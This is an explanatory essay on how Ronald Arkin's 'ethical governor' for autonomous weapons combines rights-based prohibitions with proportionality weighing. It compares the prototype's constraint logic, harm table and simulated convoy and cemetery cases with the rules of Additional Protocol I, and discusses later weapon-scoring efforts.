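# Combining Rights-Based Rules and Proportionality Weighing in One Machine Decision System

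## The rules of attack and the two kinds of moral reasoning in them

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, is the body of treaties and customs that govern conduct in armed conflict. Part of it protects people held by an enemy, such as prisoners. Another part governs whom and what an armed force may attack, how much harm to bystanders it may cause, and what it must do to reduce that harm. Some of these rules of attack forbid an attack whatever it would achieve, while others depend on weighing the harm an attacker expects against the military gain. In 2006 Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, began a project to put both kinds of rule into one machine. The project produced the "ethical governor", a software component that checks a robot's proposed use of force against a set of prohibitions and then against a calculation of proportionality.

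### Duties, results and side constraints

Philosophers call moral reasoning deontological when it judges an act by duties and rights that hold even when breaking them would bring better results. Suppose a patrol behind enemy lines takes a prisoner. Guarding him slows the patrol, and killing him would probably save several of its members. On a deontological view they may not kill him, because he has surrendered and has a right not to be killed, however many lives are at stake.

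Consequentialist reasoning judges an act by its results. Suppose a commander has good reason to believe that bombing a residential district would kill a thousand people and bring about a surrender that saves ten thousand. A consequentialist who accepts those figures and expects no worse effects later must conclude that the bombing is right. Utilitarianism is the version that favours whichever act produces the most total welfare, counting everyone. Most utilitarians would dispute the commander's figures or point to how such bombing affects the conduct of later wars, but these objections still judge the bombing by its results.

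The American philosopher Robert Nozick made the deontological idea more precise in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He argued that rights are side constraints on action, meaning that nobody may violate them in pursuit of any goal, including the goal of protecting rights. Someone who treats the right not to be killed as a side constraint would refuse to kill one innocent person to stop five such killings, even though the goal of minimizing violations would favor doing so.

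Reprisals present the same choice in war. A reprisal is an otherwise unlawful act committed to make the other side stop its own violations. Article 51(6) of *Additional Protocol I* (1977), the main treaty on the conduct of attacks, bans all reprisals against civilians, so a party may not attack the enemy's civilians even to protect its own. The United States rejects a blanket ban on the grounds that the possibility of reprisal may deter violations and so leave civilians better protected, as Michael Schmitt, a law professor at West Point, explains in *The United States and (Most of) the Rest* (Articles of War, 2024). The ban has the form of a side constraint, but in objecting to it the United States treats the protection of civilians as a goal.

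### The rules in order

The four Geneva Conventions of 1949 mostly protect people who are out of the fight or in enemy hands. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) notes in a 2021 factsheet that the Conventions left gaps over how combatants must behave and how to protect civilians from the fighting itself. States adopted two Additional Protocols in 1977 to fill those gaps. The first Protocol codified the proportionality rule, which none of the four Conventions had done.

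The first rule is distinction. Article 48 of *Additional Protocol I* requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct their operations only against military objectives. Article 51(2) forbids attacks aimed at civilians, who lose this protection under Article 51(3) only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Under Article 52, an object such as a building or a bridge is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances of the time. At this stage, military advantage is only a condition for calling an object a target, and the attacker does not yet weigh it against anything. In cases of doubt, Articles 50(1) and 52(3) require the attacker to presume that a person is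 a civilian and that a house, school or place of worship is in civilian use.

Article 57 then requires those who plan or decide on an attack to take precautions. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, and choose means and methods that avoid, or at least minimise, incidental harm. Incidental harm is civilian death, injury or property damage that the attacker foresees but does not aim at. They must also warn civilians where circumstances permit, and call off the attack if it becomes clear that the target is protected or the harm would be excessive. When several objectives offer a similar advantage, Article 57(3) requires the attacker to choose the one that endangers civilians least.

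The proportionality rule in Article 51(5)(b) bans an attack if the incidental harm the attacker may expect is "excessive" compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage" the attacker hopes to gain. Article 57 repeats the ban as an instruction to planners and as a ground for cancelling an attack under way.

An attack can satisfy the duty of precautions and break the proportionality rule, or the reverse, though the two are easy to confuse because both concern incidental harm and both appear in Article 57. Suppose an attack on an ammunition store at noon would probably kill two civilians, that two deaths would not be excessive for the advantage, and that waiting until evening would spare them without hampering the operation. Attacking at noon would satisfy the proportionality rule but violate the duty of precautions. Now suppose a commander has taken every precaution, including choosing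 the least harmful means she has, and still expects excessive harm. The proportionality rule forbids her attack. The ICRC's *The Principle of Proportionality*, a 2023 paper on cyber operations, states explicitly that this limit binds a party even when it has no more discriminate weapon or tactic available.

Some objects have additional protection. Article 53 bans hostile acts against monuments, works of art and places of worship that form part of a people's cultural or spiritual heritage. Article 54 bans starving civilians as a method of warfare. It also bans destroying crops, livestock or water supplies to deny them to the population, with narrow exceptions. One exception lets a state defending its own territory depart from this second ban within that territory when military necessity is imperative. Article 56 protects dams, dykes and nuclear power stations, even when they are military objectives,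 if an attack may release water or radiation and cause severe civilian losses. The attacker may not weigh the military advantage against those losses. The protection ends only on listed conditions. A dam loses it only if the enemy uses the dam outside its normal function in regular, significant and direct support of military operations, and attacking it is the only feasible way to end that support.

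The United States opposes Article 56. Schmitt reports in Articles of War that, in the US view, there can be valid military reasons to attack the works it covers, and the rules of distinction and proportionality already protect nearby civilians. Two legal systems can therefore protect the same dam differently, one through a fixed prohibition with a short list of exceptions and the other by weighing each case.

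### Who is bound

The Dutch government's Treaty Database listed 175 parties to the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* in July 2026. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed it in December 1977 but never ratified it. The database does not list Israel, India or Turkey as either signatories or parties. In *Statement at the 75th General Assembly Sixth Committee*, Gross (2020), an American legal adviser, told the United Nations that her government still had "significant concerns" about many aspects of the treaty.

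The proportionality rule binds even states that have not joined Additional Protocol I, because it is also part of customary law, which arises from general state practice and binds states without a signature. Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2005), in *Proportionality in Attack (Rule 14)*, part of the ICRC's study of customary law, concluded that state practice establishes the rule for both wars between states and civil wars. The Protocol does not bind the United States, so American forces follow the customary rule, and the Department of Defense's *DoD Law of War Manual* (2015) lists proportionality and distinction among the principles of the law of war. It is less clear how much else of the Protocol the United States accepts as custom. *The Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities in Additional Protocol I* (2011) reviewed official American documents to try to determine this, because no single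 authoritative list existed.

The prohibitions written into software would therefore differ from one armed force to another. A machine built to the full Protocol would contain a separate rule for dams, while one built to the American reading would apply only the general rules of distinction, precautions and proportionality weighing to them.

### A prohibition with a comparison inside it

The proportionality rule combines deontological and consequentialist reasoning. Like distinction and the special protections, it takes the form of a ban. Article 51 of the Protocol lists disproportionate attacks among the indiscriminate attacks it prohibits, so no one may launch one, however useful it would be. But deciding whether the ban applies requires weighing consequences. To judge whether an attack on a church breaks Article 53, a planner has to know what the building is, whereas Article 51(5)(b) requires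 the planner to estimate the expected civilian harm and the anticipated military advantage and compare them.

Delegates at the diplomatic conference that drafted the Protocol argued over this tension, as the legal scholar Sari recounts from the records in *Indiscriminate attacks and the proportionality rule* (2025). Several states, including Romania, Iraq, Egypt and Poland, opposed any proportionality rule, arguing that a ban on excessive civilian deaths would in effect permit the rest. Others found the draft too vague. A third group replied that soldiers and civilians are often so closely mixed that no army would obey a ban on all incidental harm, and that some limit was better than none. The conference accepted the rule once the parties agreed to tie it to the precautions of Article 57. France still voted against Article 51, arguing that the complexity of paragraph 5 would hamper defence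 against an invader, but it entered no reservation to the article when it joined the treaty in 2001.

### Why the comparison is not utilitarian

The proportionality rule compares harm with benefit, but it is very different from the utilitarian reasoning it is often mistaken for. Let *H*(*a*) be the incidental harm a planner expects from attack *a*, and *M*(*a*) the concrete and direct military advantage. The rule forbids *a* when *H*(*a*) is excessive in relation to *M*(*a*), and otherwise neither forbids nor requires it. (How to judge "excessive" is a hard question.) A utilitarian estimates the total welfare *W* that would follow from each available option, including doing nothing, and picks the option with the highest *W*.

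The quantity *M* is much narrower than anything in *W*. The ICRC excludes advantages that are solely political, psychological, economic, financial, social or moral. "Concrete" excludes speculative gains, and "direct" excludes gains that are remote or would appear only in the long term. A planner may consider an attack made up of several actions as a whole, but may not treat the entire war effort as the attack. So a commander who hopes that a bombing will break civilian morale and bring an early peace cannot count the lives saved by that peace, though they might be the largest item in a utilitarian's sum.

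The harm side is selective in a different way. It covers only civilians and civilian objects, so the deaths of enemy soldiers do not count, although soldiers have welfare like anyone else. The attacker's own soldiers may count on the advantage side. When Australia ratified the Protocol, it declared that military advantage includes the security of the attacking forces. The ICRC also reads the harm side as including foreseeable indirect effects, such as harm to civilians from a power grid failure, while the advantage must be direct. Adding up welfare would give no reason to treat the two sides so differently. The rule does agree with utilitarianism in counting a civilian on the enemy's side as much as one of the attacker's own, since, as Sari notes, it does not admit considerations of citizenship or allegiance.

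On the common view, as Sari describes it, an attack must satisfy distinction before proportionality is considered. An attack aimed at civilians fails under Article 48, so its advantage is never weighed, however large. Article 57(5) also rules out reading the precautions article as authorising attacks on civilians. Utilitarianism has no such prior test and treats the deliberate killing of a civilian as a harm, perhaps a very great one, that a large enough benefit can outweigh.

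The proportionality rule limits incidental harm but does not require the best outcome. Under it, an attacker with five lawful options may choose the third best, or not attack at all, however great the benefits would be. The duty of precautions comes closest to optimisation, because it requires attackers to minimise incidental harm and to prefer the least dangerous of several similar targets. Even then, they minimise only one kind of harm, and the law takes their military purpose as given.

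A defender of consequentialism can reasonably reply that a rule's content may be non-utilitarian even though the case for having the rule is utilitarian. Much of the drafting debate was about results. An ICRC representative told the conference that an impracticable ban would damage the credibility of humanitarian law, and that the merit of a limited rule was that armies could observe it. Sari similarly argues that belligerents will not respect rules that make them lose the war. This seems a good consequentialist argument for a rule that people apply without doing a utilitarian calculation, but it concerns the people who write the rules. A machine that applies the rules needs their content, and a designer who replaced that content with a welfare total would have built a machine that follows a different law.

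### How Arkin's project came to use both labels

The United States Army Research Office began funding Arkin's work in July 2006. His final report, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009), describes the project's two objectives. The first was to survey opinion on lethal robots among soldiers, policymakers, roboticists and the public. The second was to embed in a robot's controller an ethical code consistent with the laws of war, the military's code of conduct and the rules of engagement, which are a military's orders on when its forces may or must use force in a given mission. Arkin called the result an artificial "conscience", and hoped that robots with such limits might act more humanely than people do under extreme stress.

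The survey gave some support for basing the code on law. Seventy-two per cent of respondents agreed that the ethical standards listed in the questionnaire apply to robots, and 84 per cent agreed that they apply to soldiers. The more specific a standard was, the more readily respondents applied it to both. They ranked the laws of war as the most applicable and "additional moral standards" as the least. But 56 per cent found it unacceptable for an autonomous robot to take human life. The figures are weak evidence about the general public, because the typical respondent was an American or Western European man in his twenties or thirties who already viewed robots favourably, and only 11 per cent of respondents were women.

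Arkin, Ulam and Wagner use the two philosophical labels together in a later overview of the work, *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*. They describe a "deontological (rights-based)" perspective, which they find encoded in laws of war such as the Geneva Conventions, and a utilitarian one, which they use to calculate proportionality. They derive the utilitarian perspective from double effect, the doctrine that a harm that is wrong to intend can be permissible as a foreseen side effect of a sufficiently important good. The labels follow their division of the engineering, in which prohibitions became constraints that the robot may not break and proportionality became a search for the response that achieves the military purpose with the least collateral damage.

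"Rights-based" is a fair name for the constraints, which work much like Nozick's side constraints. "Utilitarian" only loosely describes the other half, the search for the least harmful way to reach a military end. That search is closer to the duty of precautions than to the proportionality rule, and it leaves out most of the welfare a utilitarian would count. The least harmful attack available may also still be excessive, and the proportionality rule separately prohibits such attacks.

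## How the ethical governor combines prohibitions and weighing

Arkin built a working prototype of the ethical governor in 2009 with his Georgia Tech colleagues Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan. It supervised a simulated armed aircraft in MissionLab, the laboratory's software for specifying and simulating robot missions. The name comes from James Watt's governor for the steam engine, which kept the engine within safe limits. Arkin's version sits between the robot's ordinary control software and its weapons. When the control software generates a proposed attack, the governor passes it on, changes how the robot will carry it out, or blocks it.

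The robot has a set *P* of possible responses, which includes some unethical lethal ones. The governor must keep these from reaching the weapons. The 2009 design replaces any such response with a null response, so the robot does nothing lethal and resumes its mission. Arkin and colleagues later also let the governor substitute an acceptable alternative. The prototype applies prohibitions, obligations and a proportionality calculation in a fixed order to decide which attacks are acceptable.

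### One decision from proposal to release

The procedure runs only while the robot is authorised to use lethal force, a military necessity exists and someone has assumed responsibility. When the control software proposes an attack, an evidence module gathers sensor data, mission data such as the boundaries of the permitted area, and any outside intelligence. It turns these into true-or-false statements, for instance that the target is inside a permitted zone or near a medical facility, and recomputes them for every new proposal. If the system's certainty about the target's identity is below a threshold set before the mission, the robot does not attack.

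The governor then tests the statements against its constraints. Each constraint has a type (prohibition or obligation), its origin in the law or in the mission's orders, descriptions for human readers, an on/off switch, and a logical formula. The formula for cultural property, "TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark", is true when the system has identified a target and the target is near a cultural landmark. Constraints from the law of war stay in a long-term store, and changing them requires special two-key permission. Constraints from a particular mission's rules of engagement go into a short-term store.

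The governor first checks the set of active prohibitions, C_forbidden, without considering the size of the military gain. If any formula in the set is true, the governor blocks the attack and reports which constraint stopped it, so that the robot or a human commander can make another plan.

Even when an attack violates no prohibition, the governor permits it only if at least one formula in C_obligate, the set of active obligations, is true. Otherwise, the aircraft flies on without attacking. One obligation in the prototype is "Enemy convoys must be engaged."

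The design needs this step because the law of war consists mostly of prohibitions. An attack that violates none of them is permissible, but it may still be pointless or contrary to the commander's plan. The obligations come from the rules of engagement, and Communications of the ACM describes them as "human-generated". The robot therefore attacks only the kinds of target that people have ordered it to attack. An obligation cannot outweigh a prohibition, and an attack that the orders require can still fail the proportionality calculation, so "obligation" is a misleading name for one more necessary condition.

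If programmers omit a prohibition, the remaining ones may all be false, and the governor then allows an attack it should have blocked. If a commander omits an obligation, C_obligate may contain no true formula, in which case the robot holds its fire. With both sets empty, the robot would never attack. This is a sensible default for an armed machine, but it protects only against gaps in the orders, not gaps in the encoded law.

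### The search for an acceptable attack

An attack that passes both sets goes to a component that estimates incidental harm, which Arkin's group calls collateral damage. The component starts with the weapon most effective against the target and examines each release position from which that weapon would neutralise it. For each position it checks the prohibitions again, because a change of position can bring a hospital inside the area of damage. It then estimates the resulting "carnage" and keeps the position with the least. If that level of carnage is acceptable for the target's level of military necessity, the governor releases the attack with that weapon and from that position. Otherwise the component repeats the search with a less effective weapon. If no weapon remains, the governor blocks the attack.

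The prohibitions apply before and during the weighing. They first determine whether the robot may attack the target at all, then rule out particular ways of attacking it. No reduction in expected casualties can justify attacking from a position that violates a prohibition.

The main algorithm printed in 2009 went straight from "optimize proportionality" to "engage target". It gave no instruction for a failed search, although the accompanying text explained that the governor would then suppress the attack. The 2012 version by Arkin and colleagues added the missing branch, so the robot engages only "if proportionality can be achieved".

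To decide how much harm is acceptable, the prototype looks it up in a table. The original table sets five levels of military necessity against four levels of collateral damage and marks each combination as permissible or forbidden. The same information fits in two columns:

| Military necessity of the target | Greatest collateral damage permitted |
|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 | Medium |
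| 4 | Medium |
| 5 (highest) | High |

Arkin, Ulam and Duncan called these values purely hypothetical, and they also invented the weapon statistics used in the search. The form of the table matters more than how much level 2 permits or the fact that levels 3 and 4 are identical, because the form would stay the same with any other values. The proportionality rule requires an attacker to compare the harm expected from one attack with the advantage anticipated from it. The table replaces that comparison with a limit that someone set earlier for a whole class of targets, and during the mission the robot only has to put its estimate of the harm into the right category.

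### The cemetery and the convoy

Arkin's group demonstrated the design in two simulated encounters. In both, the aircraft flew a set route with orders to attack gatherings of enemy soldiers, small convoys and tanks, but only inside two designated zones. The group gave the targets a necessity level of 2, so the table allowed at most low collateral damage. It also set the control software to propose an attack on every enemy target it identified, so the governor had attacks to stop. The group expected the control software in a deployed robot to have its own ethical limits.

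In the first encounter, which Arkin and colleagues based loosely on a real event, the aircraft finds enemy soldiers attending a funeral in a cemetery inside a permitted zone. The evidence module records that the target is an identified gathering of soldiers inside the zone. It also records that the target is near a cultural landmark, because the prototype classes cemeteries as cultural landmarks. This second record makes the cultural property formula true, and the governor blocks the attack without estimating civilian casualties or using the necessity table. A more valuable target or the absence of civilians would not have changed the result.

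In the second encounter, the governor reaches the weighing stage. The aircraft identifies an enemy convoy with a hospital close by to the west, a heavily populated apartment building to the north and a stationary taxi to the south. Attacking the convoy is not itself prohibited, and the order to engage convoys creates an obligation to do so. The governor then searches for a release position. It rejects any that would damage the hospital, because that is prohibited, and any that would damage the apartment building, because the harm would be too great for the target's necessity level. It selects a position for a guided bomb that spares both buildings but leaves the taxi inside the area where civilians may die. The published account describes a potential civilian death there as acceptable at this level of necessity.

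A fixed rule protects the hospital, however important the convoy is. (The treaty text quoted in the prototype forbids making a hospital "the object of attack", and the encoded rule, which covers any damage to one, is arguably stricter.) The apartment building's protection depends on the table. At necessity level 5, the search would still favor a position that spared the building, but if none existed, the governor could approve an attack that destroyed it. No limit protects the people in the taxi even at level 2, because one death counts as low collateral damage. Their only protection is the search for the least harmful position, which could not help them here.

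Waiting a few minutes might have helped them, because by then the taxi might have left or the convoy might have moved on. The search varies the weapon, the pattern of fire and the release position, but not the time of the attack. Timing is among the most obvious precautions under Article 57 of *Additional Protocol I*. A commander might have good reasons not to wait, such as the risk of losing the convoy, but the prototype cannot take such reasons into account because it never compares attacking now with attacking later.

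### Where the weighing falls short of the law

At necessity level 5, the table permits "high" collateral damage, its highest category. No estimate can exceed that limit, so the weighing can no longer stop an attack. "High" has no upper bound, so an attack expected to kill fifty civilians and one expected to kill five thousand would receive the same answer. The prohibitions would still apply, and the search would still look for a less harmful position. Under the proportionality rule, however, no military advantage is great enough to make every amount of civilian harm lawful. The prototype therefore does not apply that rule to the most important targets, where an attacker is most tempted to accept heavy civilian losses.

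A designer could fix this by adding a fifth category of harm that is forbidden at every level of necessity. That would limit the harm allowed in the worst cases, but it would also replace part of the weighing with another prohibition, and someone would have to justify the number at which that prohibition began.

The order of the search causes a different problem. Suppose the most effective weapon would probably kill two civilians from its best position, and a slightly less effective one would probably kill none. If the table tolerates two deaths, the algorithm returns the first weapon and never tests the second. It finds the least harmful release position for a weapon but doesn't compare harm across weapons. If the second weapon was feasible, the attack would violate the duty of precautions.

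One reason to start with the strongest weapon is that a weaker one may fail and make a second attack necessary, endangering civilians again. In the prototype's invented statistics, a guided bomb has a 90 per cent chance of neutralising a small convoy, a missile 20 per cent and a gun 2 per cent, so few people would call the gun a feasible alternative. But the algorithm also starts with the stronger weapon when two are almost equally effective.

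This also fits poorly with the principle that Arkin's group meant to implement. The political theorist Michael Walzer argued in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) that soldiers must not intend civilian deaths and must also intend to reduce them, making sacrifices to do so. Arkin calls this the principle of double intention. The prototype's search gives up no effectiveness to spare civilians until expected civilian losses exceed the limit in the table. A better version would estimate the harm from every weapon that is likely enough to succeed and choose the least harmful. Its designers would then have to decide how much effectiveness to give up to save one civilian life, which the published algorithm does not address.

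The governor's measure of harm also differs from the legal one. Its estimate of carnage includes damage to structures and casualties among civilians, friendly forces and enemy combatants, whereas the proportionality rule counts only harm to civilians and civilian objects. The published description gives no method for adding these items together. In the convoy demonstration, Arkin's group compared release positions by expected civilian casualties, which is closer to the legal measure.

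Both demonstrations ran entirely in simulation and assumed that the aircraft could identify what it was looking at. Arkin and colleagues conceded in 2012 that existing technology could not discriminate targets accurately enough in most situations. They expected machines to surpass people eventually, through faster processing, a wider range of sensors and data from many vantage points. Arkin's 2010 *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* had called the work "very preliminary" and listed translating law into machine-usable form and recognizing combatants among the "daunting problems" that remained.

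The demonstrations show that the logic works as intended when the evidence is correct. They reveal little about what happens when the evidence is wrong, and the architecture gives some cause for concern. Arkin's group described the governor as forcing a second opinion before the robot uses lethal force. The governor reasons separately from the control software, but apart from any outside intelligence, both rely on the same perception system. If the sensors miss the people in the taxi, neither the prohibitions nor the harm estimate will take them into account.

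### Learning from harm after an attack

Arkin and Ulam added the ethical adaptor, a partial remedy for bad estimates. As Arkin and colleagues describe it, the robot assesses the damage after each attack, using its sensors and reports from people on the ground, and compares it with the governor's earlier estimate. If the actual harm exceeds the estimate by more than a set threshold, a variable called "guilt" increases. Criticism from human operators can also increase it. Arkin and colleagues stress that the name does not imply that the robot feels anything.

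After an attack in situation *j*, the robot's guilt increases by *a*ⱼ(*β*ⱼ − *θ*), where *a*ⱼ is between 0 and 1 and *θ* is a threshold fixed for the robot before the mission. *β*ⱼ is an adjustment from the operator plus a weighted sum of friendly casualties, civilian casualties, civilian casualties beyond what the target's necessity allowed, and damage to civilian structures beyond what that necessity allowed. Guilt cannot decrease during a mission. As it grows, the robot loses access to its weapons, beginning with the most destructive. At the maximum, it loses all of them until people have reviewed what happened, but it can still do other work, such as reconnaissance. An operator who takes explicit responsibility may be able to override the restriction.

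In one simulated mission, a robotic helicopter attacks a target after the governor predicts no civilian casualties. Ground forces then discover that two civilians have died, and the aircraft detects that a nearby civilian building is badly damaged. The adaptor is designed to respond to this kind of error. The comparison adds no guilt for harm the governor predicted correctly, so it would have added none if the bomb in the convoy scenario had killed exactly as many people in the taxi as predicted.

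The governor applies prohibitions before considering results, whereas the adaptor lets bad results accumulate until they create a prohibition, which then holds whatever the next target is worth. Military necessity weakens this safeguard, however. A mission of high necessity can have a lower *a*ⱼ, so the same unexpected deaths add less guilt. High necessity also raises the amount of harm allowed, which shrinks the two quantities that count only harm above that amount. A commander who sets necessity too high would therefore allow more harm in an attack and weaken the adaptor's correction afterward.

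Researchers have since extended the idea of a governor beyond weapons. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) traces the idea from Arkin's design to "consequence engines", which filter possible actions by simulating their outcomes, and to systems that combine learned estimates of risk with explicit rules. The paper proposes keeping a running total of a machine's deviations from acceptable behaviour, which it calls "mechanical guilt". It contrasts this with governors that judge individual actions or short plans, although Arkin's adaptor had already accumulated guilt over a whole mission. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (2026) describes a civilian governor for robot arms. This governor uses a small language model, trained on everyday moral judgements, to infer ethical intent from written task descriptions, and treats ethical control as a layer that continuously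 supervises risk.

### From governing attacks to scoring weapons

Arkin's later work moved from controlling a weapon during a mission to testing it beforehand, as part of ASIMOV, a programme of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). ASIMOV aims to measure how ethically difficult a military scenario is and how ready an autonomous weapon is to operate in it. DARPA (2024) named seven contractors that December, including Lockheed Martin, the software company Kitware and the University of New South Wales. It stressed that the programme was not building weapons or designing algorithms for them. The programme's manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible."

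*Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Ronald Arkin, Alan Wagner, and Leete Skinner and Mark Hoffman of Lockheed Martin, sets out one approach. Wagner had worked with Arkin on the original project. The four presented the paper at CASE's 2025 *Workshop on Ethical Considerations in Robotics and Automation*. Arkin's online publication list also includes their April 2026 follow-up on measuring ethical difficulty.

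The 2025 method starts with the claim that a weapon acts ethically and breaks it into smaller claims until each can be checked against evidence. The resulting "Ethics Knowledge Graph" was still under development when the paper appeared, and the paper does not score any weapon. Evaluators would combine the difficulty of the mission, the weapon's capabilities and design, and its behaviour in many simulated variants of the mission. The paper reuses the sixteen-year-old example of the convoy between the hospital, the apartment building and the taxi, but now describes the building as only "potentially" heavily populated.

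A score would have a number for legal compliance and optional letters for ethical abilities beyond it. Zero means that the proposed use is illegal, 1 means that it meets the legal minimum as a military lawyer defines it, and higher numbers mean percentage improvements on that minimum. Zero works like a prohibition because no letter can offset it. The letters cover considerations that the governor left out, such as honour and help with difficult choices. The paper also discusses whether a lawful attack might turn the population against the attacker and create new enemies. The proportionality rule largely excludes such long-term effects, so the new method covers more than the law does here.

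In another respect, it makes the law look narrower than it is. The letter A stands for double intention, the effort to reduce civilian harm as far as possible, which Arkin and colleagues place "above and beyond the legal requirement". Much of that effort is already a legal duty under Article 57. They also define proportionality as using no more force than the military objective needs. Even that minimum can cause excessive civilian harm, so a test built on this definition could allow attacks the proportionality rule is meant to forbid. The original governor was closer to the law because, below the top necessity level, it blocked any attack whose expected harm was too great for the target's military necessity.

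Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025), a University of New South Wales group with US defence funding, treat the weighing differently in *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*. They give each simulated scenario one score for force protection, which stands in for military advantage, and another for proportionality. They then add the two scores using weights that a computer derives from how much each score varies across simulations. In their invented example, scenario 1 averages 15 for force protection and 4 for proportionality, while scenario 2 averages 8 and 10. One method gives weights of 0.54 and 0.46, which puts scenario 1 ahead by 9.94 to 8.92. A method that also uses a human expert's expectations gives weights of 0.07 and 0.93, which puts scenario 2 ahead by 9.86 to 4.77.

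Akay and colleagues conclude that human judgement has to enter the process, and the reversal supports them. A deeper problem is that in a weighted sum, a high enough score for force protection can compensate for any shortfall in proportionality, so proportionality is no longer a limit. Arkin's table, despite its faults, did set a limit at its first four levels. The method also derives its weights from variation, so if casualties are high in every scenario, they vary little and receive less weight, as Akay and colleagues point out. Under the law, the number of civilians an attack is expected to kill matters just as much when the alternatives are equally deadly. The group suggests that an autonomous weapon could use the method to decide whether to fire, where this flaw would be much more serious than in a planning tool.

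Kitware and its partners have gone furthest in testing an actual agent, though still in simulation. In *REBAR*, Diller, Barnes and colleagues (2026) ran a small drone through search missions to find and report military assets such as a mobile radar. They generated 215 configurations by varying factors such as how well the target was concealed, how many civilians were present and how close they were. The drone classified military objects and bystanders well and usually accomplished its mission. However, it did badly at refraining from marking targets near bystanders, even in the easier configurations, and Diller and colleagues concluded that it should not be deployed where civilians are likely to be present.

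Under their scoring rule, each test has a difficulty rating, and a group of tests receives the lowest rating among those the drone passed. A separate "confidence" figure gives the share of tests it passed. In the worked example, a drone that passes tests rated 30, 80 and 50 scores 30 with full confidence. If it fails the test rated 30, its score rises to 50 and its confidence falls to two-thirds. Anyone who looked only at the score would think the drone had improved. If the failed test was a prohibition, the violation would appear only as reduced confidence, whereas the governor would have blocked the attack.

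The drone apparently failed near bystanders because nothing in its rules for engagement made the presence of civilians count against marking a target, even though it could recognise them. The conditions that Diller and colleagues list for engaging a target concern only its identity: confident detection, views from several angles and consistent labels from one camera frame to the next. A separate check on each proposed action, of the kind Arkin designed, is meant to take bystanders into account. Diller and colleagues tested a single agent and describe no such check in it, so their result supports the case for having a governor but does not show whether one would work.

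## Writing treaty rules as prohibitions a machine can test

Before the ethical governor can check a prohibition, a programmer has to turn a sentence of law into a formula whose terms a machine can mark true or false. The prototype's formula for cultural property, "TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark", is short enough to compare with the law almost word by word. The comparison shows how much a programmer can change a rule while seeming only to make it precise.

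### From "directed against" to "near"

Article 53 of Additional Protocol I bans only hostile acts "directed against" cultural property. In the formula, the target is a group of soldiers or a vehicle near the landmark. Arkin's group replaced the test of what the attacker is aiming at with a test of distance, which a machine can measure. They also widened the protected objects to include any cemetery and left out every exception.

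The law deals separately with damage to a landmark near a target. A 1999 protocol to the Hague Convention on cultural property, which Britain's *Cultural Property (Armed Conflicts) Act 2017* reproduces, applies the duty of precautions and the proportionality rule to such property. A state that has joined the protocol must therefore weigh the likely damage to a chapel beside an ammunition store. The protocol covers nearness in a different article, which requires the parties to avoid placing military objectives near cultural property as far as feasible. The prototype always stops an attack on a target near a landmark, even if the aircraft could use a gun that would barely mark the building.

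The hospital rule departs less from the law, because the treaty not only bans attacks on hospitals but also requires the parties to respect and protect them, which comes closer to the governor's ban on any damage. Rao and Breitegger (2025), in *Reaffirming IHL's specific protection of hospitals*, explain that the duty to respect a hospital also forbids other military interference with its medical work. A blast that cut the power to an intensive care unit could arguably breach that duty, but one that only cracked a garden wall would not. As the policy institute Chatham House notes, civilian healthcare facilities are also civilian objects under the general rules, so incidental damage to them ordinarily counts in the proportionality weighing.

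Lawyers disagree about whether the proportionality rule covers military medical facilities. According to *Wounded Combatants, Military Medical Personnel, and the Dilemma of Collateral Risk*, the US Department of Defense's manual indicates that it does not, while the ICRC's 2016 commentary holds that it does. The article rejects both readings. A designer can avoid taking sides by banning all damage to these facilities, but that rule would be stricter than either side's.

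### When extra protection is a good design choice

There is a good case for making a machine stricter than the law. Refusing a lawful attack breaks none of the rules of attack, and commanders already impose stricter limits through rules of engagement. A margin around a church or a hospital also allows for errors in perception and aim. If the machine holds its fire, a human can still consider the attack.

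But strictly protecting one object can increase the harm to others. Suppose that, in the convoy scenario, one release position would crack the hospital's outer wall and hurt nobody, while another would spare the wall and probably kill the people in the taxi. The governor discards the first position before it estimates any casualties, and then accepts the second. The duty of precautions would favour the first. The governor rejects it because the programmers absolutely prohibited a small harm that the law would weigh against other harms.

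An absolute ban on attacks near landmarks also rewards an enemy who parks military vehicles beside shrines, which parties are supposed to avoid under the 1999 protocol. And if the ban blocks many attacks that commanders know to be lawful, they will want to switch it off. Doing so would also remove the ban on attacking the landmark itself, because both are in the same formula.

A better encoding would use one constraint to forbid targeting the landmark or hospital, and would count incidental damage to it in the harm estimate. A commander who wanted a safety margin could add one as a rule of engagement. The prototype lists "Laws of war" as the origin of its cultural property constraint, although the programmers added the margin themselves. This label puts the margin under two-key protection, and an operator who reads the governor's report would be told that the law forbids an attack it may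 allow.

### Which rules translate well

Rules about fixed places, such as mission boundaries and dams, are the easiest to encode because the places can be stored as coordinates. The 1999 protocol encourages states to prepare inventories of cultural property in peacetime, and programmers could load these as a map. However, a map can only show that an object is protected, not that it is unprotected. The ICRC's *Reaffirming the obligation to protect medical facilities and support their functioning* (2025) points out that medical facilities may be mobile or temporary, so a machine that treated every unlisted building as unprotected would miss a field hospital that opened yesterday.

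Protections that a place can lose are harder to write as testable prohibitions. Under Article 19 of the Fourth Geneva Convention (1949), a civilian hospital keeps its protection unless someone uses it, outside its humanitarian duties, to commit "acts harmful to the enemy". Even then, protection may end only after a warning, with a reasonable time limit where appropriate, has been ignored. Rao and Breitegger note that no treaty defines these harmful acts. In practice, states have treated using a hospital as a firing position, an ammunition dump or a shelter for healthy combatants as harmful. Article 19 excludes nursing wounded soldiers and storing small arms taken from them that staff have not yet handed in. Rifles that a camera detects in a ward may therefore be there lawfully.

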